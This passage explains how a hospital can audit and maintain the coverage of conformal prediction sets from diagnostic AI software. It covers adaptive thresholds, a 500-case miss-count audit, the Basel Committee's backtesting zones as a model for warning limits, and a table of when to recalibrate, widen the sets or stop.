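If the developer doesn't know which settings will be in use, they can calibrate under each one and keep the loosest threshold. In tests by Doula and Mühlhäuser, this brought coverage back to the target in nearly every case but made the sets larger. Mixing calibration cases from all the settings didn't restore coverage, which was only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro.

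A method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021 moves the threshold as results arrive. After each case, the software updates its working error rate:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 points, which makes the next sets longer, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. The two balance when one set in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the cases keep changing.

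This method works best when results come quickly, as they do for a daily market forecast, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The method also controls only the average error rate over time, so it could offset too many misses among gravely ill patients with too few among routine ones. If the model becomes very inaccurate, the working rate can fall to zero, and the software then lists every option.

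### An audit of 500 cases

A hospital can check its error rate with the following procedure:

1. Write down the target, the groups to check and the limits for a warning before looking at any results.
2. Draw 500 cases at random from all those in which the software produced a set, not just from those with a confirmed diagnosis.
3. Have experts establish the right answer without seeing the set. An automatic judge that accepts bad answers would hide misses.
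4. Count the misses overall, in each group and for each set length, because short sets can miss more often than the average.
5. Record the average set size and the share of sets that list every option.

If the true error rate is 10%, an audit of 500 cases should find about 50 misses, with a standard deviation of 6.7. Only about one such audit in 40 would find more than 63, so a count above 63 is a reasonable warning. This limit would catch a true rate of 15% about 92% of the time, but a rate of 12% only about 31% of the time.

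A warning can occur even when nothing has changed, because a threshold based on 99 calibration cases may have been too strict from the beginning. If we account for that possibility, about one audit in five would find more than 63 misses without any shift. With 999 calibration cases, about one in 20 would. Frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit has a one in 40 chance of a false alarm, a hospital that audits every month has about a 26% chance of at least one in a year.

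In 500 cases, the hospital should see about 5 misses if the true error rate is 1% and about 10 if it is 2%. If it set a warning at 10 misses, it would get a false alarm about 3% of the time when the true rate is 1%, but would fail to detect a true rate of 2% almost half the time. It would need to check about 1,300 cases to have a 90% chance of detecting the higher rate with about a 5% chance of a false alarm.

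The overall number of misses can also match the promised rate when the lists fail grave patients. In the invented case, a typical sample of 500 contains 450 routine patients with about 22 misses and 50 grave patients with about 28. The total of 50 is what was promised, but 50 grave patients should have only about 5 misses, and 10 or more would be a warning. If the grave group were smaller, the hospital would have to check extra cases from it and report them separately.

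Checking many groups, however, can raise false alarms. If a hospital checks 20 separate groups of 100 patients, and true coverage is 90% in all of them, there is a better than even chance that at least one group will show 84% or less. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that picking the worst of many overlapping groups exaggerates the coverage gap. A group that shows low coverage in one audit should therefore be checked again on new cases, unless the possible harm is too serious to allow the delay.

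Tracking the scores of the right answers can show more than counting misses. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared scores before and after a shift on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The tasks with catastrophic failures had differences of 0.68 to 0.96. A smaller drift could warn a hospital before many right answers cross the threshold.

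### How bank supervisors count exceptions

Bank supervisors have used a similar audit since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, described it in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank's model estimates value at risk, which here is the daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year.

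The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, divide the results into three zones. The last two columns follow from the probabilities that the Committee publishes:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | Chance if true coverage is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
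| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A single cut-off at five exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models with twice the promised error rate. According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the amber zone exists because no single cut-off keeps both kinds of mistake rare. A bank in that zone can present more evidence about its model, but usually has to hold more capital. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the capital requirement or may forbid the model.

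For other sample sizes, the Committee starts the amber zone at the number of exceptions where the cumulative probability for an accurate model reaches 95%, and the red zone where it reaches 99.99%. Under this rule, for 500 hospital cases at a 10% error rate, the amber zone runs from 61 to 76 misses and the red zone starts at 77.

Two other parts of the banking rules would suit a hospital. Banks must document and explain every exception, and a day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The rules also test each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level has to switch to a standard formula, even if the bank as a whole is in the green zone.

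But the zones don't account for the size of the losses or penalize a model for having too few exceptions. A hospital that used only the zones would approve software that lists every possible diagnosis for every patient, because that software would never miss the correct one.

### When to recalibrate, widen the sets or stop

The right response depends on whether the model still produces the right answer as a candidate and whether recent cases with known answers are available:

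| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone plans to change the model, prompt or settings | Recalibrate with the new version before using it |
| 64 to 76 misses in 500, with most right answers just outside the sets | Recalibrate on recent cases |
| Too many misses in one group with plenty of cases | Give the group its own threshold |
| Too many misses in a small group | Widen its sets, and never use a stricter threshold than for everyone else |
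| A new kind of patient, with few confirmed diagnoses so far | Widen the sets, or refer these patients if a miss could be fatal |
| 77 or more misses in 500 | Stop until someone finds the cause |
| The model often fails to produce the right answer at all | Stop, and change the model or draw more candidates |
| Coverage on target, but most sets too long to review | Stop showing sets and refer the cases |

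Recalibrating after a model update takes little work for multiple-choice questions, because the developer only has to run the new model on the old cases, whose correct answers are still valid. For free text, experts also have to judge the new model's candidate answers.

The hospital can also use the audited cases as the new calibration set. With 500 cases and α = 10%, the new threshold is the 451st smallest score. The hospital then needs different cases to test that threshold.

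Widening the sets is a temporary measure, because nobody knows how much wider they need to be until more results arrive. If the hospital stops using the sets, physicians work without them, but the software can keep running in the background. The hospital can show the sets again once a new audit finds that these hidden results meet the limits, both overall and for the grave conditions.
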